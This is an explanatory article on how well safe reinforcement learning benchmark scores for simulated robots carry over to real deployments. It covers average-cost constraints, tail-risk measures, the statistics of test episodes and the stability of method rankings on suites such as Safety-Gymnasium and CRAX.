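# How well safe reinforcement learning benchmark results transfer to real deployments

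## What do safe reinforcement learning benchmarks measure?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the outcome. It then adjusts itself so that highly rated actions become more likely. The resulting rule, which maps observations to actions, is called the policy. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events at each time step, such as a collision or speeding. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost within a limit that a person has chosen.

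Researchers compare safe reinforcement learning methods almost entirely in simulation, on shared sets of tasks called benchmarks. A typical paper reports that a new method keeps its cost under the limit on most of the tasks and earns more reward than other methods. An operator of warehouse robots or a chemical plant needs to know what they can conclude from such a result about their own system. That depends first on what the score counts, which situations it covers, and which limit it is compared against.

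### The constrained problem

Most of the field writes the problem down as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions available in them, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and its limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the common standard for safety research of this kind. With a single kind of cost it reads:

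maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy and d is the cost limit. J_r(π) and J_c(π) are the average total reward and average total cost per episode, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The averages cover everything that varies between episodes, including the starting layout and any randomness in the policy's choices. In a benchmark, the simulator's physics determine how one state leads to the next, so J_c depends on the simulator as well as the policy. The same policy has a different J_c on a slippery floor, and the formula doesn't limit how large the difference can be. Stricter constraints exist, such as a cap on the probability of a bad episode, but the popular suites use the average.

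A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe event. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable, and the designer cannot tell in advance from the size of the fine how many collisions the finished policy will cause. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

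Lagrangian methods do this adjusting quite literally. They train the policy on the quantity

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

where λ, which is never negative, plays the part of the fine. Training alternates between two steps. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and changes it slightly in the direction that raises reward minus λ times cost. Then it compares the measured cost with the limit and moves λ in proportion to the gap: up if the policy averaged 40 against a limit of 25, down if it averaged 10. When λ starts near zero, a policy can run well over the limit before the fine has much effect. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, start λ at 0.001 in their software library. They report that a λ which moves too fast makes training oscillate, while one which moves too slowly delays convergence.

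Another approach uses a trust region, which caps how far a single update may change the policy's behavior so that estimates from the old policy's data remain roughly valid for the new one. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and three co-authors published in 2017, searches that region for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. In theory, this keeps the policy's cost near or below the limit throughout training. But the predictions rely on local approximations, and in Ray and colleagues' experiments CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task.

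### One task from start to finish

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, set the pattern for many later suites. One of its simplest constrained tasks is Goal at level 1 with the Point robot. Point moves on a plane and has two actuators, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The *Goal* page in the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, the suite that succeeded Safety Gym, lists one goal area, eight hazards and one vase, placed at random in a square three units wide. The hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. The vase is solid, but hitting it carries no penalty at this level.

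The robot locates these things with three simulated lidars, one for the goal, one for the hazards and one for the vase. (A real lidar measures distance by bouncing light off objects.) Each simulated lidar divides the full circle around the robot into 16 directions and returns a reading for each, out to a range of three units. These readings and 12 more from the robot's own motion sensors make 60 numbers per time step.

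The simulated lidar only loosely resembles real lidar. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, the standard version loops through the simulator's list of objects and calculates the readings from their positions. Each sensor detects only one kind of object, so a vase can never hide a hazard. Users can switch to a version that casts rays as real lidar does, which the documentation describes as "significantly more difficult". The original suite adds no noise to the robot's actions by default, according to its source code, *engine.py*.

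At each time step the robot receives a reward of β(D_last − D_now), where D_last and D_now are its previous and present distances to the goal and β is a scaling constant. The reward is positive when the robot moves closer to the goal and negative when it moves away. The robot gets a bonus for reaching the goal, after which the simulator puts a new goal somewhere else and leaves the rest of the layout unchanged. The episode ends after 1,000 steps. The robot also incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazard and no cost for other steps. A robot that heads straight for the goal and spends eight steps crossing a hazard adds 8 to its total cost.

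Safety Gym lets users choose the cost limit. Ray and colleagues used 25 in their experiments, and later benchmarks have largely kept it. In a 1,000-step episode, a limit of 25 allows the robot to spend 2.5% of its time in hazards. When Ji and colleagues ran this task, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard learning method that ignores cost, averaged a reward of 26.3 and a cost of 48.2. A Lagrangian method built on the trust-region algorithm TRPO averaged a reward of 19.0 and a cost of 22.9, which is within the limit. An operator can strictly conclude from this only that the policy spent about 23 of every 1,000 steps in areas it was supposed to avoid, across random arrangements of eight circular hazards and with the simulator supplying the positions of the objects.

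The full suite combines three robots (Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo) with three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing the right button, pushing a box) and two densities of clutter. That gives 18 constrained environments. Researchers can use nine more, which have no unsafe objects, to debug ordinary learning. Some tasks add solid pillars, wrong buttons, or moving objects called gremlins. The random layouts prevent a policy from memorizing one safe path, but mostly the arrangement of the scene changes, while the robot's mass, motors and sensors stay the same from one episode to the next. Ray and colleagues describe the environments as inspired by safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them.

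They recommend three measures:

- the average total reward per episode;
- the average total cost per episode;
- the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs over the whole of training divided by the number of time steps.

A policy that exceeds the limit ranks below every policy that stays within it. If two policies both stay within the limit, one ranks above the other if it does better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other measure.

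All of this takes the cost function as given. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a badly written cost function yields an unsafe policy, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human judgments, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do, since a rule against striking people is the same whatever a robot is assembling. But even if the rule carries over, a policy that obeys it in one setting may break it in another.

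### Why OpenAI built Safety Gym, and where training stayed

Ray and colleagues measured the cost rate because they expected, in 2019, that training would move out of simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and into the real world. They observed that most successes of reinforcement learning had come from simulators, but argued that for many problems a good enough simulator would not exist, above all where people interact with the system. Trial and error in the real world can cause harm, because a program that has not yet learned what is dangerous will sometimes try it. OpenAI gave the example of a factory arm that flails at random at the start of training while people work nearby. The problem of learning without causing such harm is called safe exploration, and Safety Gym was a tool for studying it.

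Even a good score would have been alarming for that purpose. A run of 10 million steps, the length that Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car, can have a cost rate of up to 0.025, or 250,000 unsafe steps, and still count as having roughly met the limit throughout training. Ray and colleagues pointed out that the standard methods learn only from fresh experience, so these methods have to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them. They hoped that methods with a memory or a predictive model of the environment would do better.

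Benchmark research has mostly not moved into the real world. Ji and colleagues repeated the prediction in 2023, yet they listed trying their policies on physical robots as future work. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares a new method for hard safety constraints with ten earlier methods on Safety-Gymnasium, training each policy for 20 million simulated steps. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trains for 500 million. A physical robot that acted twenty times a second without a pause would need more than nine months to take that many steps. *CRAX* describes large-scale simulation as a route by which policies reach physical robots "in some cases".

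Work on real deployment, such as *SPiDR* (2025) and *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), also addresses the safety of policies that are trained in a simulator and then used on a real system. With this approach, harm during training hardly matters. The important quantity is the cost incurred on the real system, which none of Safety Gym's three measures covers. Ray and colleagues did suggest using the suite to study transfer, for example by training a policy at level 1 and moving it to level 2, but both levels are in the same simulator.

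### What the later suites added

Safety-Gymnasium is the direct successor to Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues at Peking University rebuilt the original on current software after a component it relied on stopped receiving updates in 2021. They added two robots, tasks with several cooperating agents, and a family of running tasks in which the cost depends on speed, and they made the original's rudimentary camera input more realistic. In one group of tasks, a pair of simulated hands throws and catches a ball, with a cost whenever certain finger joints leave a permitted range of angles. They also released implementations of 16 algorithms and an analysis across 54 environments. They say the transfer of their results to complex real applications "may be limited".

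Two suites from 2022 are closer to control engineering. Safe-control-gym, by Zhaocong Yuan and colleagues, includes balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor. Users can disturb the robot's inputs, state and inertial properties to check whether a policy still works on a machine that differs somewhat from the one it trained on. Of the suites described here, it comes closest to being designed to test transfer. Bullet-Safety-Gym, by Sven Gronauer, resembles Safety Gym but runs on a different physics engine, with shorter episodes and a wider choice of bodies, including a ball and a drone.

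*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) avoids the danger of exploration by using offline learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot gather more. Its benchmark suite, DSRL, contains over 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks, with filters that thin out the data or add misleading episodes. A hospital or industrial plant with years of logs would be in a similar setting. However, the DSRL episodes come from policies running in three simulators (Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive), and the trained policies are also tested in simulation.

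*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tests perception in six environments built on the engine of the video game Doom. The policy sees only a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels, without lidar readings that already identify each object. It has to judge, for example, whether a ledge is close enough to jump to, or whether a rocket will hit a bystander by the time it lands. The cost can reflect severity, so that a longer fall incurs a higher cost. According to the paper, however, the suite lacks accurate physics and visual fidelity and does not aim to reproduce the full complexity of real applications.

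CRAX, the most recent of these suites, runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older suites. Tomilin and colleagues use the extra speed to do ten independent training runs per result, compared with three for Ray and colleagues. CRAX's eight tasks come at three levels of difficulty, and a policy still counts as safe when its average cost is below 25.

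Taken together, these additions have made the simulated tests broader, harder and cheaper to repeat. None of the suites scores a policy on a physical machine. (An older collection, AI Safety Gridworlds, has even less physics: its tasks are small two-dimensional puzzles.)

### What can carry over

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) contrasts it with internal validity, which concerns whether a measurement is reliable within the test, for example whether repeating it gives the same result. More runs per method, as in CRAX, improve internal validity but not external validity, because ten runs in one simulator share all of that simulator's errors. *Making Intelligence* (2022), a study of the values built into intelligence tests and machine learning benchmarks,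 adds that external validity has several forms and that choosing which to check is a judgment about what matters.

Three properties of a safe reinforcement learning result might carry over from a simulator to a real system. The first is the level, which is how unsafe a policy is. If a policy averages a cost of 20 in simulation, the level transfers when it also averages about 20 on the real system. The second is the ranking, which is the order of two policies by safety. The third is the failure type, which is the way policies fail. An operator deciding whether to switch a machine on needs to know the level. A team choosing between two training methods can manage with the ranking, and an engineer designing a barrier or an emergency stop mainly needs to know the failure type.

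Evidence from image recognition shows that models' accuracy can fall on new test data while their ranking stays the same. Researchers rebuilt the test sets of well-known benchmarks by the original procedure and ran existing models on the new images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, but kept their order. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) draws the same lesson from this work, noting that every model lost accuracy.

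It is doubtful how far this reassurance extends, because the new photographs were collected the same way as the old ones, and moving from a simulator to a robot is a much larger change. Even in image recognition, results offer less assurance when the change is larger. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a study by Piérard and colleagues which found that predicting how vision methods will rank in new domains is far from a solved problem. Unlike an image classifier, a controller also changes what it observes next with each action, so a small error early in an episode can lead it into situations it never encountered in training.

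With a cost limit, unlike with a plain accuracy score, the ranking also depends on the absolute level of each method's cost. CRAX gives the win to the method with the highest reward among those whose cost stays under 25. Suppose policy A earns more reward at a cost of 24 and policy B earns less at a cost of 10, so A wins. If both costs double on the real machine, A's cost rises to 48, which is over the limit, while B's rises only to 20, so B wins. B is still the safer policy, as it was in simulation. A benchmark's list of winners can therefore mislead even when its order of safety is right.

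Failure type is the hardest of the three to determine from a benchmark. A policy might accumulate a cost of 23 by clipping the edges of many hazards on fast turns, or by getting stuck in one hazard for 23 steps. A real robot would need a wider safety margin to address the first problem and a way to get free to address the second. Safety Gym provides a separate cost signal for each kind of unsafe object, which would show whether a robot had trouble with pillars or with gremlins. However, the standard protocol merges these signals into one number per step, and the published score is the average total per episode.

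## Does a passing score mean the policy is safe?

A policy passes most of these benchmarks if its average total cost per episode stays within the limit, commonly 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Very different policies can have the same average. Suppose policy A takes exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while policy B takes none in 97.5% of its episodes and 1,000 in the other 2.5%. B's average cost is 0.025 × 1,000 = 25, the same as A's, so both pass.

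Other measures distinguish the two policies, but which one looks safer depends on the measure. The violation rate, the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step, is 100% for A and 2.5% for B, so B looks much safer. In the 5% of episodes with the highest cost, however, the average cost is 25 for A and 500 for B, because half of those B episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the other half have a cost of zero.

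Whether an operator should choose policy A or B depends on what the hazards represent. If a single step in a hazard contaminates a batch of medicine, B ruins one batch in 40 and A ruins every batch. If the hazards are hot spots that a robot can cross briefly but not stay in, A does no harm and B destroys the robot in one run out of 40. If they are rough patches of floor that wear down the wheels, the two policies do equal damage and the average is the right measure.

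B's costs are about as uneven as they can be with an average of 25. Since cost is never negative, at most 25/K of episodes can have a cost of K or more, which is 2.5% when K is 1,000. A passing score therefore limits how often an episode goes completely wrong, but only to one in 40.

Even an optimal policy can do much more damage in some episodes than in others. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If damage may never exceed five units in an episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average damage has to stay within a limit c, the optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time, which is 5/6 for a limit of five. Both policies average five units of reward and five of damage, but the policy with the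 average limit does no damage in one episode out of six and more than ten units in about 13% of episodes.

### Other ways to write the constraint

Write C for the total cost of one episode and c_t for the cost at step t. The usual constraint is then E[C] ≤ d, where E is the average over episodes and d is the cost limit. A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad episode instead:

P(C > K) ≤ δ

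K is the total cost that an operator will tolerate in one episode, and δ is the share of episodes that may exceed it. When K is zero, δ caps the violation rate, which suits a requirement such as a maximum probability of collision per flight. A larger K suits a budget that every episode has to meet on its own. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative constraints in general with an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. An average limit would fit this example badly, because energy left over from one trip doesn't help a car that runs out on another.

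Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du ≤ d

Here q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes exceeds. To estimate CVaR at α = 5%, a researcher sorts the episodes by cost and averages the 5% with the highest cost, which gives the 25 and 500 in the example. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. CVaR is suited to cases where the size of a rare loss matters as well as its probability, such as damage to an expensive machine.

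Constraints can also apply to single moments. Ray and colleagues mention a version that holds separately in each state s:

E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for every state s

This constraint averages only over the actions a the policy might take in that state, so safe behavior in one state cannot offset unsafe behavior in another. It suits a machine with a few especially dangerous configurations. A similar constraint, E[c_t] ≤ d_t at every step t, is weaker than it looks. B is unsafe at any given step with probability 2.5%, and so is A if its unsafe steps fall at random times, so both would satisfy a limit of 0.025 per step.

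Almost-sure constraints are the strictest, because they must hold with probability 1:

P(C ≤ d) = 1, or P(c_t ≤ d_t) = 1 at every step t

The total-cost version fits the car's battery if it must never run flat. The per-step version fits a speed limit that changes along a road, an example from *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates per-step constraints with planetary exploration and healthcare, where the system has to be safe even while it is learning.

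| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Suitable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, E[C] | 25 | 25 | Wear, energy bills |
| Violation rate, P(C > 0) | 100% | 2.5% | Collisions, contamination |
| Episodes over budget, P(C > 25) | 0% | 2.5% | A battery or dose budget per episode |
| Mean of worst 5%, CVaR | 25 | 500 | Rare but very large losses |
| Total never above 25 | Met | Not met | A budget with no exceptions |
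| No unsafe step ever | Not met | Not met | Hard physical or medical limits |

None of these measures detects a policy that is safe only because it does nothing.

Training with a stricter constraint doesn't guarantee a safer policy. *Saute RL* (2022) aims to keep total cost within a limit with probability 1 by adding the remaining budget to what the policy observes. If the limit is 25 and the robot has used 20, the policy's input includes 5. The total stays within the limit exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. But when Tomilin and colleagues tested a version of this method on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, it kept even its average cost below 25 in only 6 of the 24 combinations, while a Lagrangian method that constrains only the average did so in 23. The probability-1 guarantee applies to the exact solution of the problem, which training only approximates.

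A low enough average limit can do the work of a chance constraint. Every episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

At an average cost of 25, this inequality is useless because it only limits the probability of a violation to at most 25, and no probability exceeds 1. An operator would have to set the cost limit at 0.01, or 1/2,500 of the usual limit, to guarantee a violation rate of at most 1%.

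Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a drone. Training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, possibly because one yes-or-no result per episode gives little information. They therefore constrained a cumulative cost and derived its limit from the violation rate they wanted. This cost limit can be far too strict. For example, a policy that is unsafe for 500 steps in 1% of its episodes meets a 1% cap on unsafe episodes, but its average cost is 5, 500 times the limit of 0.01.

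### Severity and duration

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, each step costs either 0 or 1. A robot that brushes against a vase incurs the same cost as one that hits it at full speed, and a robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard still incurs only 1. Some tasks in CRAX have graded costs, which grow with how deep a foot lands in a hazard zone or how far a body rises above a height limit. But the threshold for these tasks is still 25, the same as for tasks that only count forbidden contacts, so a cost of 25 can mean quite different amounts of harm.

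Ray and colleagues justify adding up costs by arguing that equal sums typically correspond to equal risk. That is true if each unit of cost does the same damage whenever it occurs. But an electric motor may survive 25 separate moments of overload because it cools between them, and burn out if all 25 come in a row.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that captures duration, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They illustrate the need for it with two paths of similar total cost, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with no more than three. For each training episode, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length. They then take the largest value in each batch of episodes and average over batches:

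EMCC = E[max over the batch of (longest unsafe run / episode length)]

They calculate this separately for each third of training and report only the worst tenth of the batches, similar to CVaR.

Their own test environment, Circle2D, has episodes of 50 steps in which a policy earns more the closer it gets to the center of a forbidden circle. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, which constrains CVaR instead of the average, both had a cost rate of 0.11, meaning that 11% of all their training steps were unsafe. But in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, or about 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row. The real difference is probably larger, because CPO's figure takes the maximum over batches of ten episodes, while WCSAC's batches contained one episode each.

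EMCC can also mislead when read alone. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest late EMCC values, about 0.2, on three of the four levels, but Eckel and colleagues found that its policies walked straight through the forbidden zone. The crossing takes about nine steps, so the unsafe run is short, but the final policies' average cost was 9 or more, well over the limit of 5. They recommend reading EMCC together with the total cost.

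Total cost can also make a policy look safer simply because its episodes are short, a problem EMCC avoids. In a simulated running task, an episode ends early if the robot falls, which leaves less time to accumulate cost. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower total cost on this task than a competing method, SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB.

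### Harm during training and after deployment

EMCC and the cost rate measure what happens while a policy is learning, so they matter to an operator only if the policy learns on a real machine. They also predict poorly how the finished policy will behave. On the hardest level of Circle2D, WCSAC had long unsafe runs late in training, but its final policies averaged a cost of 0.01. CPO had shorter unsafe runs, but its final policies averaged 8.28, which is over the limit.

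Eckel and colleagues also ran CPO on the Point robot's Goal task at level 1, and the result was a milder version of policy B. The cost rate was 0.01, well below the 0.025 that corresponds to a limit of 25, but the final policies averaged a cost of 42.6. The worst half of the test episodes averaged 85.2, exactly twice the overall average, so the other half must have had zero cost.

Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate doesn't fully describe safety even during training. A run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, and a long run can have a low rate despite many unsafe steps early on. For example, if a robot takes 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 by the ten-millionth step, although the number of unsafe steps is the same.

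Proofs offer only limited assurance of safety. Wachi and colleagues' survey lists which methods come with a proof of safety during training, after it, or both. It lists no proof of either kind for TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, two of the most common baselines. Methods with a proof of safety during training typically use per-step constraints. Offline methods do no harm during training, but that doesn't show the finished policy is safe. Mestres and colleagues prove a high-probability bound on violations throughout training, but acknowledge that their experiments don't meet some of its conditions, including the number of trial episodes per update.

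### How much a clean test can show

Suppose a policy completes n test episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate per episode is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which that probability is at least 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. This is the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate.

Tomilin and colleagues test each final policy in 128 episodes. Even if none of the 128 had a safety violation, the violation rate could be as high as 2.3%, and a warehouse robot that runs 100 such episodes a day could break a safety rule about twice a day. Their ten training runs per method don't lower this bound, because each run produces a different policy. The bound assumes that the test episodes are independent and resemble those the robot will face in deployment.

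Averages from small tests are unreliable too. On Safety-Gymnasium, Eckel and colleagues evaluated each final policy in 10 episodes. Policy B would have a 78% chance of getting through 10 episodes without a bad one, which would give it an average cost of zero. Over 128 episodes, that chance drops to 4%. But a policy that has bad episodes twice as often as B, with a true average cost of 50, would still have an 11% chance of passing a 128-episode test with a cost limit of 25.

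Running enough episodes to show that violations are rare is easy in simulation but slow on a physical robot. Showing a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation, or 30 million steps if each episode lasts 1,000. Tomilin and colleagues report a top speed of about a million steps per second for CRAX, so the test would take half a minute. A physical robot with ten-second episodes would need three and a half days of continuous operation. Halving the acceptable rate doubles the number of episodes needed.

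Road deaths show how much testing a safety claim can require. In the RAND report *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used a benchmark for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the necessary distances range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Test fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving could not demonstrate the cars' safety before release.

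Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has driven about that distance, mostly by operating its service. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million driverless miles with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%.

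Safety can be assessed much sooner for frequent events, such as crashes, than for rare ones, such as deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, the robotaxis had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference too large to be chance. Over the same distance, human drivers would cause about half a death on average, so a record without any deaths would be almost no evidence that the robotaxis cause fewer. An operator can infer the rate of severe incidents from the rate of minor ones, but only by assuming that whatever reduces minor incidents also reduces severe ones.

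### The case for average cost

Average cost is popular partly because it adds up over time steps just as reward does, so Lagrangian methods can subtract it from the reward and run existing learning algorithms unchanged. Wachi and colleagues call chance constraints, by contrast, quite challenging to solve directly, and note that most researchers resort to approximations or strong assumptions, such as motion that follows known linear equations. They add that almost-sure constraints usually reduce the reward. Using average cost as a common measure also lets readers compare methods from papers written years apart.

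Designers can change the cost function as well as the limit. If the first unsafe step of an episode has a cost of 1 and later ones have a cost of 0, the average cost equals the violation rate, and a limit of 0.01 is a chance constraint. The problem with policies A and B comes less from averaging than from the limit of 25 and the fixed cost per unsafe step, which researchers reuse from paper to paper without deriving them from an application. However, counting only the first unsafe step makes the cost signal sparse again, which is probably why training stalled for Mestres and colleagues.

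Average cost is a sound measure when harm accumulates, no single episode can do irreparable damage, and the operator runs enough episodes for the average to matter. Energy use, wheel wear and small delays fit this description. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a point beyond which reducing the cost brings no meaningful gain. That seems right for wear or noise, but for collisions with people the point is at or near zero.

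Researchers could also publish more results from the tests they already run. Mestres and colleagues plot the violation rate throughout training, and researchers can calculate that rate from the 128 separate totals that any 128-episode test produces. The average of the worst 5% would be a rough estimate because it would cover only six episodes, but those six would include at least one of policy B's disasters in about 96% of tests.

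## Can the benchmarks still tell good methods from bad ones?

A team choosing between two training methods needs only their ranking to carry over to the real machine, but that ranking must first be stable in simulation. If method A beats method B in one set of training runs but loses in the next, or wins with default settings but loses after some tuning, at most one of those orders can match the order on the machine, and the simulation results can't show which. The real machine also differs from the simulator in friction, sensor noise and delays all at once, so a ranking that changes with the random seed can't be relied on to hold there.

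This argument applies to comparisons between methods, which are what published tables rank. Anyone who picks a method from such a table has to train a new policy with it, usually on a new task and with new settings. The argument doesn't apply to an operator who already has two trained policies, because freezing both and running each for 100,000 simulated episodes settles their order in that simulator.

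### Are the tasks too easy?

Even a stable benchmark is of little use once it is saturated, meaning that the leading methods score too well or too similarly to be told apart. The best evidence that scores have become too good comes from a method that plans ahead. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trained a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next and what reward and cost will follow. In one version, the program tries 500 short action sequences inside this model before each move, favors those with low predicted cost and high predicted reward, and repeats the search around the best ones. In another version, the policy practices on episodes simulated by the world model and then acts without planning.

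SafeDreamer reduced its cost to nearly zero on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera input. It earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, at 94.3% less cost. On two of the tasks it matched DreamerV3, a similar learner that does not take cost into account. The usual cost limit of 25 looks lenient beside these results, and Huang and colleagues used a limit of 2. However, they gave the robot a rear camera as well as a front one and tested each policy in only ten episodes. Even ten episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation in one episode out of four.

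The same tasks are still not trivial for methods without a world model. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) compared their method, IP3O, with eight other constrained methods at a cost limit of 25. IP3O gives a small bonus for staying under the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. On the Goal and Button tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, IP3O earned competitive rewards but still frequently broke the limit. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues retrained a Lagrangian method on a Safety-Gymnasium running task to check their CRAX suite against it, and the method's cost kept oscillating around 25.

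Some tasks produce scores too similar to separate the methods. Ji and colleagues call the differences in reward on their running tasks negligible. That is true of the four-legged Ant, on which seven of eight constrained methods earned between 51% and 55% of unconstrained PPO's reward, but not of the Swimmer, where the range was 47% to 91%. On the easiest Point Goal task in CRAX, five methods had costs between 24.8 and 25.2 and rewards between 33 and 37. These methods all steer toward the cost limit, so their costs hardly distinguish them.

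### What remains hard

The tests are far from saturated when the policy has to learn from images or when the constraint is tight. In the Doom-based suite HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues trained six methods for 500 million steps, with five runs per method that differed only in their random seeds. They call PPOPID arguably the most effective. It is a Lagrangian method whose penalty depends on how large the excess cost is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

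On Remedy Rush, where the policy collects health items and avoids poison, PPOPID earned 75% as much reward as unconstrained PPO on the easiest level and 25% as much on the hardest. On Precipice Plunge, where the policy climbs down into a cave, the share fell from 95% to 11%. PPOPID's safety cost stayed near or below the limit in all four cases.

Safety may make part of this gap unavoidable, but some of it comes from poor training. When PPOPID trained on the three levels of Remedy Rush in turn, its reward on the hardest level was 18.8, compared with 6.7 when it trained for the same number of steps on that level alone. Perception also matters, since painting every object in a fixed color for its type raised PPOPID's reward by 21% on a task with cluttered scenery.

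CRAX also has a camera mode, with 64-by-64-pixel images. On five of its eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from these images, not even PPO, which had no constraint to satisfy. On the other three, every method earned less than it did with the usual sensor readings, and the constrained methods no longer reliably met the limit.

No constrained method solves the hardest level of Spider Lift, even with sensor readings. A six-legged robot has to walk forward while keeping four of its feet off the floor. The five methods that stayed under the cost limit earned rewards between 0.0 and 0.1, while PPO earned 15.6 with a cost of 136. P3O, one of the five, gets credit for a win because its reward of 0.1 was the highest among the safe policies.

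### Who wins on CRAX

The CRAX comparison is unusually large. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and PPO on each of the 24 combinations of task and level, with ten seeds and 128 test episodes per policy. The winner is the method with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. The last column below shows the wins recounted from their published scores with a limit of 25.5 instead.

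| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Combinations under the limit | Wins at 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Penalizes cost only above the limit, and increasingly while the excess lasts | 8 | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Finds the best nearby policy within the limit, then fits the network to it | 6 | 83% | 5 |
| CRPO | Raises reward when cost is under the limit, otherwise lowers cost | 3 | 58% | 5 |
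| PPOLag | Adjusts a fine until cost meets the limit | 2 | 96% | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the fine with a more responsive controller | 1 | 79% | 1 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the policy's input | 1 | 25% | 1 |

PPOLag, the plain Lagrangian method, stays under the cost limit in almost every combination but wins only two. The scoring gives no credit for a margin of safety, and PPOLag often leaves a large one. On level 2 of Point Goal, it had a reward of 16.7 and a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS had a reward of 73.3 and a cost of 24.6. An operator might still prefer PPOLag's policy because its cost could triple on the real robot and remain under the limit of 25.

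Caution is only part of the explanation. On level 2 of Point Push, where the robot pushes a block to a moving goal, PPOLag learned the task less well than FOCOPS, earning a reward of 10.9 compared with 40.5 at almost the same cost.

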